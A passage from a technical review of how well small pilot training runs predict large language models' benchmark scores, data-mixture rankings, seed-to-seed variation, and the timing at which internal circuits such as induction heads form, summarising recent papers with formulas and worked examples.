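The smooth score can improve while accuracy doesn't. For example, if a math problem takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of solving the problem is p²⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, the loss per step falls from 0.69 to 0.36 nats, but the chance of a correct answer rises from one in a million to 0.08 percent. Accuracy on a benchmark with a few hundred questions would be zero both times. At p = 0.8 the model solves 1.2 percent of such problems, and at p = 0.95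 it solves 36 percent.

Multiple-choice accuracy can stay flat for a different reason. If the probability of the right option rises from 1 to 5 percent while a wrong option stays at 10 percent, the model still answers incorrectly.

The two-step method assumes that the target model will turn probabilities into correct answers at the same rate as the models in the outside pool, which were trained on different data with different recipes. Errors in the two steps can also add up, so the benchmark forecasts may be less accurate than Marin's loss forecast.

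### Forecasts that worked

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the smooth score and fit accuracy directly to compute:

−log Q = A / C^α

Q is accuracy, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. C is compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. The resulting curve is S-shaped. With α = 0.2, for example, a model with 50 percent accuracy would score 65 percent with ten times the compute and about 1 percent with 1/10,000 of the original compute.

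Krajewski and colleagues trained models with up to 17 billion parameters, fitted the curve to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs, and forecast runs up to 6.7 times as large. The average error across twelve benchmarks was 2.0 percentage points, though it was 5.6 points on GSM8K. In a separate comparison, the direct curve was off by 1.5 points and two versions of the two-step method by about 4.5. But the extrapolation was much shorter than Delphi's, which was 300 times, and the fit excluded any run that scored less than 5 points above chance.

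Another approach is to find a better smooth score. In *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model*, Koh, Suk and colleagues (2025) found that a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition math problems, was noisy and even drifted downward during training. Models 13 and 32 times as large improved steadily. Their method, rBridge, has a frontier model write out its reasoning for each question, then measures the small model's loss on that text. It gives more weight to tokens the frontier model was confident about.

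On six reasoning benchmarks, this score predicted the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model at the same point in training with an average error of 1.4 points, compared with 3.7 points for the small model's own accuracy. Most of the gain came from using written-out reasoning, since the error was only 1.5 points without the weighting. Koh and colleagues think that such reasoning resembles pretraining text more closely than a benchmark's answer key does.

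In this test, however, they fitted the curve to some checkpoints of the large model and predicted others, so they needed a large model that was already trained. In a harder test, they fitted the relationship between a 1-billion and a 7-billion-parameter model on one dataset and applied it to models trained on another. The forecast for GSM8K was almost exact (8.2 percent against an actual 8.3), but the forecast for CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, was too high (54.3 percent against 44.6). For each of the five benchmarks, the method still correctly predicted which dataset would give the higher score.

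### Why only 39 percent of tasks looked predictable

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reached a much less favorable conclusion in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*. They reanalyzed 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, plotting the score on each task against the models' loss on a validation text. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39 percent). On the rest, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, scattered widely, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped.

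Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable if the relationship was close to a straight line after a simple transformation, so their result doesn't mean that forecasts fail 61 percent of the time. A task that stays flat and then improves quickly doesn't meet their definition, but an S-shaped curve like Krajewski and colleagues' might fit it well once some of the pilots are on the rising part.

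The most important condition is probably that the pilots fall in the range where scores rise with compute. Krajewski and colleagues found that extrapolation became reliable only above a certain amount of compute, which varied by benchmark. The pilots also have to cover a wide enough range of losses. Lourie and colleagues found no trend in scores on the reading test BoolQ in one set of models, but found one in another set whose losses varied more.

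Small benchmarks add noise. If a model gets half the questions right on a 100-question test, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so two models whose true accuracies differ by 3 points will often come out in the wrong order.

A forecast of an ability is also specific to the training recipe, the data and the way the ability is tested. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction with scale in one group's models but followed a clean trend in another's, and the two groups used different numbers of answer choices. Krajewski and colleagues kept their data mix and the number of tokens per parameter fixed for their main forecasts. When they replaced the mix with ordinary web text, accuracy on code and math fell to chance.

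### Giving small models hints

Pilot runs can be too small to predict an ability, as the Delphi models' results on GSM8K show. Accuracy stays at the noise floor until 10²² FLOPs, but the 10²³-FLOP model solves 25.9 percent of the problems. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) reports that an ordinary accuracy curve fitted to models of up to 10²⁰ FLOPs gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models of up to 10²² FLOPs reduced the error by only one point.

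Krajewski and colleagues predicted GSM8K scores more successfully with a similar curve, probably because a tenth of their training data came from a collection of math problems. Their error figures imply that their largest models solved roughly 60 percent of GSM8K with less than half the compute of the largest Delphi run. The scale at which an ability becomes measurable can therefore depend heavily on the training data.

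van Adrichem and colleagues make the benchmark easier by giving the models part of the answer. One method shows the model a worked solution with some of the words hidden. With half the words visible, every Delphi model from 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs upward scored above 7 percent. They then fit a single curve to all models and all amounts of help:

accuracy = L + (U − L) · σ(β₁ log₁₀ C + β₂ H + β₃)

H is the amount of help, C is compute, σ is an S-shaped function, and L and U are the lowest and highest values of the curve. The full version also has a floor for models that can't do the task at all. Because the formula adds a help term to a compute term, a hint of size H has the same effect as multiplying compute by 10^(β₂H/β₁). If a hint has the same effect as 100 times the compute, a 10²⁰-FLOP model with the hint should score about as well as a 10²²-FLOP model without it. Small models with hints can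 therefore reveal the part of the curve they couldn't reach alone, and setting H to zero gives the forecast for the real benchmark.

The most accurate version of hinting for Delphi lets a stronger model that has seen the solution influence each token of the answer. Fitted to models trained with up to 10²⁰ FLOPs, it predicted to within 3 points the accuracy of the largest model, which used 1,000 times as much compute. Across several model families and benchmarks, hinting cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

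This is the most promising result so far for forecasting an ability that the pilots lack, but the researchers already had the target's score when they developed the method. The method also assumes that help and compute trade off at a constant rate, which fits some benchmarks better than others. The main comparison leaves out cases where every model in a family scored zero without hints. Those cases matter for safety work, because a method that predicts dangerous abilities in models that turn out not to have them would raise false alarms.

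The 25.9 percent also comes from Delphi's only run at 10²³ FLOPs, and a run with another seed might have scored differently.

### Choosing training data

A developer choosing between two datasets needs to know only which one will produce the better model. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, tested whether small models can be used to predict this. They trained models of several sizes, up to 760 million parameters, on ten datasets, including Wikipedia, books and scientific papers, and measured each model's loss on six sets of test text.

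Pilots with 57 million parameters used 1/175 of the compute. On four of the six test sets, their losses explained at least 97 percent of the variation in the large models' losses across datasets. The figure was 89 percent for the Pile, a broad collection of text, and only 65 percent for SQuAD, a test of reading comprehension. With 40-million-parameter pilots, at 1/370 of the compute, agreement was weaker on SQuAD and on the quiz questions of TriviaQA but still high on the other four. (These are ratios of compute. The pilots had only 13 and 19 times fewer parameters, but they also trained on proportionally fewer tokens.)

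Pilot runs could be informative even when their accuracy was no better than guessing. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a text, the losses of small models that scored at chance still correlated with the large models' losses across datasets.

Predicting the effects of data choices may be harder than these correlations suggest, because the ten datasets differed greatly, whereas developers often choose between variants of the same mix. When Khaddaj and colleagues used pilots to select individual training documents, the large model always did better than with a random selection, but the benefit started to shrink once the pilot's compute fell to a quarter of the large model's.

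Other studies compare closer alternatives. *Olmix* (2026) reports a rank correlation of about 0.89 between pilots of at least 15 million parameters and 1-billion-parameter targets trained on the same mixtures, but only 0.73 for pilots of 1 million parameters. (A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.) Koh and colleagues ranked 25 datasets for a 1.2-billion-parameter target and put 80.8 percent of the 300 pairs in the right order, leaving about 58 wrong. *Decouple Searching from Training* (2026) warns that very small pilots tend to be inaccurate when the mixture must also serve math and code, because they train too briefly to learn those skills.

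### When the learning rate changes the ranking

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, found a problem with the usual practice of training every pilot with the same hyperparameters to make the comparison fair. The best learning rate depends on the data, and developers will tune it for the target run once they have picked a dataset. In one experiment, a 125-million-parameter model did better on a standard web dataset than on a version with stricter removal of repeated text. With a slightly higher learning rate, the stricter version did better on both loss and the average of five benchmarks.

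They explain this with the effect of a single update on validation loss:

change in loss ≈ −ηa + ½η²b

Here η is the learning rate, a measures how well the update from a dataset lines up with the direction that lowers validation loss, and b measures the curvature of the loss along the update. Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and b = 10, and dataset B has a = 0.8 and b = 4. A lowers the loss more at η = 0.01 (by 0.0095, against 0.0078 for B), but B lowers it more at η = 0.1 (by 0.06, against 0.05 for A). When the learning rate is small enough, the squared term is negligible and the datasets' ranking depends only on a.

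Wang and colleagues therefore recommend training the pilots with a learning rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. They tested this on 23 datasets, with target models of up to 1 billion parameters whose hyperparameters they tuned separately for each dataset. With normal learning rates, the rank correlation between pilots and target was below 0.75, and choosing the dataset that did best in the pilots could make the target's validation loss more than 0.25 higher than the best dataset would. With very low learning rates, the correlation rose above 0.92 for all three kinds of pilot. They also prove that low learning rates preserve the ranking of datasets in a much simpler type of network, provided the network is wide enough.

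Pilots trained with a very low learning rate have a different purpose from those trained under the same scaling recipe as the target, so the advice to use each doesn't conflict. A model trained with a very low learning rate learns little, so its loss is useful only for ranking datasets, not for forecasting the target's loss. The ranking mostly reflects how similar each dataset is to the validation text, so a poor choice of validation text could favor the wrong data. Lourie and colleagues compared two web datasets by the scores models reached on a question-answering test at a given validation loss. Which dataset seemed better depended on whether they measured that loss on web text or on code.

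All of these targets are small. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 tokens per parameter takes about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, roughly one four-millionth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

### Rankings, averages and single abilities

Small runs predict rankings better than absolute scores because some errors cancel. If a forecast is too high by the same amount for datasets A and B, the predicted difference between them is still correct. That is how rBridge could be almost 10 points off on CommonsenseQA and still pick the better dataset.

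The cancellation works best when the models differ only in the choice under study. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models from six families. The rank correlation with actual benchmark scores was only 0.33 for rBridge and 0.36 for ordinary loss. A combination of 80 statistics about how each model predicts expert solutions reached 0.81, but Patel and colleagues had to fit it to known scores on other benchmarks.

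Averages transfer well for a similar reason, since errors on different tasks partly offset each other. Lourie and colleagues found mostly irregular trends on 46 tasks, but in the study those tasks came from, the average error over tasks followed a smooth curve against loss. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) likewise finds that average accuracy on five benchmarks followed the same curve against validation loss for every model size and training strategy tested. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's average results on HumanEval from models trained with 1/1,000 of the compute, and noted that performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even though the average improved smoothly.

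Neither kind of cancellation helps much when safety researchers need to predict the level of one ability, such as the target model's ability to carry out a particular kind of cyberattack. Their best option is to design a smooth score or a set of hints for that ability, which requires correct solutions to test with.

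## How far do runs that differ only in random seed diverge?

Runs that differ only in their random seed usually reach similar losses and benchmark scores, and they go through the same broad phases of learning. Their answers to individual questions differ much more. The public evidence comes from models trained with at most 10²² FLOPs, about 1/50,000 of Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

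### Fifty runs of small models

In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained each of the five smallest models in Pythia, an open family of language models, nine more times with new seeds. Including the originals, there are ten seeds at each size from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Every run lasted 143,000 steps, or about 300 billion tokens. The seed determined both the initial weights and how the training documents were grouped into batches.

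At most sizes, accuracy on multiple-choice tests followed nearly the same path for all ten seeds. To see whether the models also chose the same answers, van der Wal and colleagues used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000 and stayed there until the end of training. The researchers suspect that the early peak occurs because all the models at first pick the same wrong default answer, so it probably doesn't reflect shared knowledge.

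They also trained simple classifiers to read linguistic information, such as parts of speech, from the models' internal values. The classifiers' scores over the course of the models' training had an average correlation of 0.99 between model sizes. Curves that all rise early and then level off will correlate strongly anyway, so this is weaker evidence of similar development than it seems.

A third analysis divided each run into phases using statistics of the weights, such as their overall size. In models of up to 160 million parameters, each phase began at nearly the same step for every seed. At 160 million, for instance, the second change of phase came at step 18,000, give or take 800. At 410 million, it came at step 35,000, give or take 24,000, even with the two worst runs excluded. The analysis defined the phases separately for each size, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that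 small models can be more consistent across seeds than slightly larger ones.

The two worst runs were the only clear outliers among the fifty. Both had 410 million parameters, the largest size, and both had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training loss. If outliers were equally likely at every size, both would be at the largest size only about 4 percent of the time. The problem may grow with scale, but two runs are too few to estimate how quickly.

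Phases learned from models with 31 to 160 million parameters were enough to identify the bad 410-million-parameter runs. However, the method needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps, which is too late to save much compute. It also fitted several phase counts to only ten final scores, so it needs to be tested on new runs.

### Why scores agree when answers don't

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions with two options each, and models choose each option equally often. Chance agreement is 50 percent, so a kappa of 0.5 means that two models give the same answer to 750 questions. This would happen if every model got the same 450 questions right and the same 50 wrong, and guessed on the other 500. The average score would be 70 percent, and the standard deviation between seeds would be

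√(500 × ½ × ½) = 11 questions, or 1.1 percentage points

Two models would disagree on a quarter of the test but have almost the same score, because most of their differences cancel.

The cancellation depends on the guesses being unrelated. If all 500 questions instead required one skill, and half the seeds learned it, the average agreement between models would be the same, but the scores would split into two clusters, at 45 and 95 percent.

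When differences between seeds are unrelated from one question to the next, the standard deviation of their scores can't exceed √(a(1 − a)/N), where a is the average score and N is the number of questions. The table compares this limit with the spread of final scores at a larger scale, using ten models that Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained for *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. Each model had 7 billion parameters and was trained on 210 billion tokens, which took about 9 × 10²¹ FLOPs. The models saw the same data in the same order and differed only in their initial weights.

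| Test | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation between seeds (points) | Limit for unrelated differences (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 1.43 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 4.09 |
| HumanEval | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

All five are below the limit, so these scores show no sign that some runs learned a broad skill that others missed. They can't rule out differences in a skill that affects only a few questions. On MMLU, where the models did no better than guessing, the spread was 0.49 points, above the limit of 0.37. This may be because a model that is guessing tends to favor one answer letter, so its answers aren't independent.

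Madaan and colleagues recommend scoring the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy, because the average score is then much larger relative to the spread between seeds. On ARC-Challenge, this ratio rises from 46 to 382. But a model that guessed at random would get most of that average score. Counting only the part above guessing, the ratio rises from about 17 to 26, and on HellaSwag it is higher for accuracy than for probability.

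### Models that improve while growing apart

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full set of probabilities that PolyPythias models give to the next token. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(p, q) = Σ p(token) · log [p(token) / q(token)]

This is how much higher model q's loss would be than model p's on text that p had generated. It is zero if the two models make identical predictions. Its average over pairs of seeds and 4,662 tokens of text went through four phases.

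Until about step 16, all models give nearly equal probability to every token, so they barely differ. From step 16 to 256, they become much more alike because they all learn how common each token is and mostly ignore the context. Between steps 256 and 2,000, they move apart quickly as they begin to use context in different ways. After that, the larger models slowly become more alike again, while the smallest models finish training about as far apart as they began.

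The loss falls throughout, even while the models' predictions diverge. For example, two models might both give the right word a probability of 1 percent at first, and later one might give it 50 percent and the other 10 percent. Both have improved, but their probabilities now differ by a factor of five.

The models' predictions were most similar on common words and on function words such as "the" and "of". They were less similar on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and on rare tokens they differed more at the end of training than at the start. An average over ordinary text therefore understates how much two models differ on unusual text.

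The timing of these phases may not carry over to other training recipes. All Pythia models used the same batch size and learning-rate schedule, and the warm-up ended at around step 2,000, just as the last phase began. Fehlauer and colleagues acknowledge that the warm-up may have influenced the results. They also found the last two phases in repeated runs of BERT, but had no early checkpoints to check for the first two. They used only five of the ten Pythia seeds, including one of the two outliers at 410 million parameters.

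### Repeated runs above a billion parameters

Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens with eight seeds. Accuracy on many benchmarks varied by 2 to 4 percentage points, although scores on HellaSwag and the loss on Wikipedia text were fairly stable. Substantial variation remained when Allen-Zhu fixed the data order and changed only the initial weights.

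These swings are compatible with the smaller standard deviations that Madaan and colleagues report. In eight draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are typically 2.8 standard deviations apart. If the swings are gaps between the best and worst seed, they correspond to standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.4 points, and Madaan and colleagues measured 0.87 on ARC-Challenge. A developer who compares two architectures with one run each could easily mistake a 2-point difference caused by the seed for an improvement.

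Large effects are easier to distinguish from seed variation. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests an extra stage of training on synthetic data before ordinary pretraining, with three seeds at 3 billion parameters. The extra stage produced large gains with every seed on HellaSwag and on LAMBADA, where a model must predict the last word of a passage. On BLiMP, a grammar test, the effect ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, while the models without the extra stage differed from one another by 1.6 points.

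Marin's Delphi suite provides the largest repeated runs. Marin describes the held-out models at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOPs as having multiple seeds, but *Meta Models* (Li and Liu, 2026) lists three runs at each of the two smaller budgets and only one at 10²³. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) also reports seven held-out runs in total.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo measured how much the Delphi seeds disagree in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026). Their measure, like the variance term in Vyas and colleagues' experiments, is the average loss of the single models minus the loss of the models' pooled prediction. After correction for the number of seeds, it was 0.0309 nats per byte of text at 447 million parameters and 0.0162 at 9.7 billion. The larger models are the 10²²-FLOP ones, each trained on 160 billion tokens according to *Delphi 1e22 (9.7B)*. Both figures are rough because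 there were only three seeds at each size.

Two models can make different mistakes and still have the same loss, so disagreement between their predictions doesn't show how much their final losses differ. The forecast of the 10²³-FLOP run gives indirect evidence about loss. Its 0.2 percent error combines the scale gap and the seed gap, so unless the two partly cancelled, this run's loss was within 0.2 percent of the average over seeds. That is roughly 0.005 nats, less than half the difference Liu and colleagues measured between seeds of their small model. But a single run can land this close to the average by luck.

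The spread between seeds is therefore mostly unknown above 10²² FLOPs. Cost doesn't fully explain this, because a run of 10²³ FLOPs costs about $225,000 at the prices assumed earlier. A frontier developer could repeat it ten times for about 1 percent of the cost of a 10²⁶-FLOP target run.

### Does the spread shrink with scale?

Small pilots generally overstate how much the predictions of large models differ between seeds. In the Pythia, Delphi and DataDecide families (DataDecide is another open set of repeated runs), Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement falls as a power law in the number of parameters, with exponents between 0.14 and 0.20. This decline is slow, since halving the disagreement takes 32 times as many parameters at the largest exponent and about 150 times as many at the smallest. In the theory of wide networks, doubling the width halves the disagreement, which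 takes about four times as many parameters if the number of layers stays the same.

The part of the reducible loss that pooling several seeds can't remove falls faster with scale than the disagreement between seeds. For Delphi, its exponent is about 0.33, compared with 0.20 for disagreement. Between 447 million and 9.7 billion parameters, disagreement therefore grew by about half relative to the error that remained after pooling. This means that disagreement in a small pilot can be larger than in large models in absolute terms but smaller relative to the remaining error. The exact ratio depends on the estimated loss floor.

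Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement in the Pythia models also falls more slowly on tokens that are hard to predict. In DataDecide models, disagreement was higher on specialized material, such as chess games and formal mathematical proofs, than on web text. A developer who extrapolates from the average disagreement on web text could therefore be too optimistic about difficult technical tasks.

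Longer training may not reduce divergence much. In small models that predict text character by character, disagreement between finished runs hardly changed beyond 25 bytes of training text per parameter. The falling learning rate, as well as the additional data, may therefore have contributed to the slow reconvergence that Fehlauer and colleagues saw.

Small pilots can badly understate how much abilities vary between seeds. If no model in the pilot can do a task, they all score zero and the measured spread is zero. In Allen-Zhu's experiments, every 1.3-billion-parameter model did no better than guessing at questions that required combining two facts, such as working out one person's birth year from another's. Repeating those runs would not show how widely larger models would vary on the same questions.

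The S-shaped curves that researchers use to forecast accuracy show how large this effect can be. If seeds shift a model's position on a simple curve of this kind by a small amount δ, the spread in accuracy is about

a(1 − a) · δ

where a is the average accuracy. With δ = 0.2, the spread is 0.2 points when models solve 1 percent of the problems and 5 points when they solve half. It shrinks again as accuracy approaches 100 percent. Madaan and colleagues describe the spread as roughly constant during training, but some of their figures fit the curve better. On HumanEval, where scores were still low and rising, the final spread was 1.75 points, compared with an average of 1.11 over the whole of training. On HellaSwag, where scores were already high, it was 0.12 compared with 0.21.

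A developer could try to measure the spread at full size by copying a checkpoint of the target run and continuing each copy with a different data order. This takes much less compute than repeating the whole run, but it would understate the spread between independent runs. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that models disagree less the more of their training they share.

The target run's own early checkpoints are more useful for forecasting because they reflect its seed. Li and Liu predicted the loss curves of the seven held-out Delphi runs from records of other runs. Adding the first 20 percent of each target run cut the average error on the rest of the curve by 56 percent. The improvement varied from run to run, and some of it probably came from correcting for the difference in scale.

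## Does the time at which internal structures form change with scale?

Pilot runs can predict fairly well when some simple structures will form in a target run. Induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, start to form after roughly the same number of updates in models of 50 million and 7 billion parameters if both use the same batch size and context length. Other abilities appear at widely varying times across seeds, and on average earlier in larger models.

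### Heads and circuits

Each layer of a transformer contains several attention heads. At every position in the text, a head assigns a weight to that position and each earlier one, then copies information from them in proportion to the weights. These weights are the head's attention pattern.

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer that stores, at each position, the token just before it. Suppose a text contains the tokens A B and later A again. In this case, B's position stores A. When the model reaches the second A, the induction head finds that position and raises the probability that B comes next.

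A circuit is a set of attention heads and other components that together perform a task. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) look for the smallest circuit that keeps the model at 80 percent or more of its normal performance when they replace the signals outside the circuit with signals from a different input. These circuits often contain less than 5 percent of the network's connections.

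Circuits can form abruptly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues in which induction heads formed in a narrow window between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. Before then, the models gained nothing from having seen a phrase earlier in the text. The researchers also built the previous-token step into the attention calculation so that the circuit could form within a single layer. Changing how the circuit forms tests whether the ability develops with it, which removing a head from a finished model can't do.

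### Updates, tokens, share of training and loss

Researchers can date when a structure forms by the number of updates, the number of tokens, the share of training completed, or the loss reached. A structure can form at the same time in two runs by one of these measures but at different times by another. For example, if it forms after 5 billion tokens in both a 50-billion-token pilot and a 5-trillion-token target run, it forms 10 percent of the way through the pilot but 0.1 percent of the way through the target.

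Loss is a good measure of how far a model has developed, across a wide range of model sizes. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia, Artetxe and colleagues, 2022) compared checkpoints of Meta's OPT models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Models with equal loss on held-out text made similar predictions and learned the same phenomena in the same order. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that models with the same loss scored alike on 12 tasks, whatever their size or number of training tokens, although models of up to 6 billion parameters stayed near chance on four of the tasks. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), abilities appeared at the same loss in models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters.

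If abilities appear at a fixed loss, they can't also appear at a fixed number of tokens, because larger models reach a given loss sooner. Suppose an ability appears when the reducible loss falls to 1.2. In the Chinchilla formula, part of that loss comes from the model's limited size, say 0.35 for a small model and 0.16 for one ten times as large. The part that depends on training length can then be 0.85 in the small model and 1.04 in the large one. With the exponent of 0.28 for tokens, the large model needs

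(0.85 / 1.04)^(1/0.28) = 0.49

times as many tokens, or about half. For an ability that appears at a reducible loss of 0.5, it needs only about one nineteenth as many. The small model can never reach 0.3, because its size alone adds 0.35. Token counts from a pilot should therefore be roughly right for things that models learn early, and increasingly wrong for things they learn later.

When runs are compared at equal loss, a pilot also provides no data below its own final loss, where trends in a larger model can reverse. Xia and colleagues generated text that was grammatical but made little sense. All the models at first learned to give this text a higher probability. The larger models later reversed and gave it a lower probability, but the 125-million-parameter model never did.

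The earliest stages of training occur in the same order even across architectures. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) examines more than 1,400 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, including two architectures that don't use attention. The models' predictions first followed how common each word is, then how often it follows the previous word, then the frequencies of longer sequences. But any language model has to learn these statistics, so their stable order is only weak evidence that more advanced abilities also develop in a stable order.

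### Stable circuits, changing heads

Tigges and colleagues followed four simple tasks through the training of the Pythia models. In one, the prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and the correct next word is "Mary". The circuit for this task includes induction heads, as well as name-mover heads that copy the right name to the end of the sentence. In models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, most induction heads appeared soon after 2 billion tokens of training. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, as the models learned the task or just before.

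The algorithm stayed the same after that, even as the heads carrying it out changed. In the 160-million-parameter model, one name-mover head took on its role at 4 billion tokens and lost it at 30 billion, and other heads replaced it. Tigges and colleagues measured how much the model's performance depended on each step of the algorithm, and found no dramatic shifts in this dependence when heads changed roles. The larger models used much the same algorithm, plus a kind of head that the 160-million-parameter model didn't use.

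This is good evidence that a small model can show how a larger one will perform a simple task, and roughly when it will learn it. The timing is only rough because the window, 2 to 8 billion tokens, spans a factor of four. The Pythia models also share their batch size and training length, so a given number of tokens always corresponds to the same number of updates and the same share of training. The results therefore can't show which of these three measures would predict the timing in a run with a different batch size or length.

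Larger models didn't always learn faster. On the name task, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion learned about as fast as the 160-million-parameter model. Each size was run only once, so this slowdown could be due to the random seeds.

Different seeds of one model can likewise assign the same work to different heads. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) examined four seeds of a two-layer, 3-million-parameter model. They measured how the loss on each token responds to small changes in each of the model's 16 heads, then mapped the tokens for each seed, placing those with similar responses close together. All four maps ended up with the same regions, including one for repeated patterns and a "spacing fin" for tokens that follow long runs of blank space. But the induction heads were heads 6 and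 7 of the second layer in one seed, and heads 1 and 3 in another.

The four seeds developed on slightly different schedules, and the spacing tokens separated from the rest of the map during training in only two of them. Seeds can therefore reach a similar organization in different ways. However, Wang and colleagues judged the similarity mainly by eye, and all four models are the same tiny size.

### A formula for induction heads

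Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, separated the clocks by training models with different batch sizes and context lengths. They dated each model's induction heads from the moment when its best head starts to attend strongly to the right token in a repeated random sequence. Then they fitted a formula to 35 models:

U = e^13.263 · B^(−0.369) · C^(−0.6155)

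U is the number of updates before induction heads start to form, B is the number of sequences per batch, and C is the number of tokens per sequence. The table compares the formula's values for sequences of 1,024 tokens with the average of three seeds.

| Sequences per batch | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens | Observed updates | Standard deviation between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2,900 | 48 million | 3,210 | 7% |
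| 128 | 1,350 | 177 million | 970 | 5% |
| 512 | 810 | 424 million | 810 | 8% |

According to the formula, if the batch is 32 times as large, the heads form after 3.6 times fewer updates but 8.9 times as many tokens. A developer who changed the batch size between the pilot and target runs would therefore get the timing badly wrong by assuming that either the update count or the token count stays fixed.

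Aoyama and colleagues repeated six settings with three seeds each, and the standard deviation of the timing ranged from 2 to 16 percent. The formula's errors for those settings reached 39 percent, so the formula can be off by more than the timing varies between seeds. The paper reports a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed tokens, but this overstates the formula's accuracy, because both token counts are the number of updates multiplied by the same known number of tokens per update. In a stricter test, which predicted the number of updates for models left out of the fit, the formula explained 77 to 93 percent of the variation.

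Adding model size to the formula didn't improve it. The estimated exponent for size was −0.003 (95 percent confidence interval −0.130 to 0.125), so a model 100 times as large could need from 45 percent fewer updates to 78 percent more. That range is modest for such a large increase in size, and the evidence that timing doesn't depend on size is better for this structure than for any other.

The formula may fail for very large batches. It predicts that the number of updates falls by 40 percent when the batch size rises from 128 to 512 sequences, but the number fell by only 16 percent. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that the number of updates stops falling once batches are large enough. If so, the number of tokens needed would grow in proportion to the batch size. The largest batches in their data contain about 2 million tokens, and frontier runs may use larger ones.

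*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) helps explain why the timing is so regular. The training examples that contributed most to induction heads were spread evenly through training. The heads continued to develop even when the researchers hid 95 percent of the examples around the time of formation. Their formation therefore seems to depend on how much training has accumulated, and hardly at all on when a particular document appears.

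### Abilities that appear at random times

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) found much less regular timing. They studied the same fifty small Pythia runs as van der Wal and colleagues, ten seeds at each of five sizes. They tested the models on four tasks: copying a string, completing a word that appeared earlier in the text, continuing a numbered list, and the name task that Tigges and colleagues used.

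Each task consisted of one prompt x with one correct next token y*. The point of emergence is the smallest t for which

p_t(y* | x) > p_t(y | x) for every other token y

where p_t is the model's prediction at step t. In other words, it is the first time the correct token becomes the model's top choice. Baherwani and colleagues assumed that a model doesn't lose the ability again, which they checked, so they could find this point by repeatedly halving the range of checkpoints.

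On the copying task, all ten seeds succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, but some of the smaller models never did. Successful models learned the task at widely scattered times, with larger ones earlier on average. In each successful run, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. The other tasks showed the same general pattern, although even small models learned to complete repeated words early, which fits the regular timing of induction heads.

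To find out what changed at the jump, Baherwani and colleagues compared the checkpoints just before and just after it. They ran the prompt through the later checkpoint and recorded every head's attention pattern. They then ran it through the earlier checkpoint, replaced the pattern of one head with the later version, and measured how much the probability of the correct token rose. A head's output is

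output = S · V

where S is the attention pattern and V is the information available at each position. The experiment replaced S but left V and all the weights as they were.

They ranked the heads by this effect, leaving out those that had only learned to attend more to the first token. Replacing the attention patterns of the top 16 heads together made the ability appear at the earlier checkpoint, but replacing those of one head did not. Copying, for example, needs both a head that attends to the previous token and a head that finds the token to copy. Before the jump, the model could already use the right information but was not attending to it.

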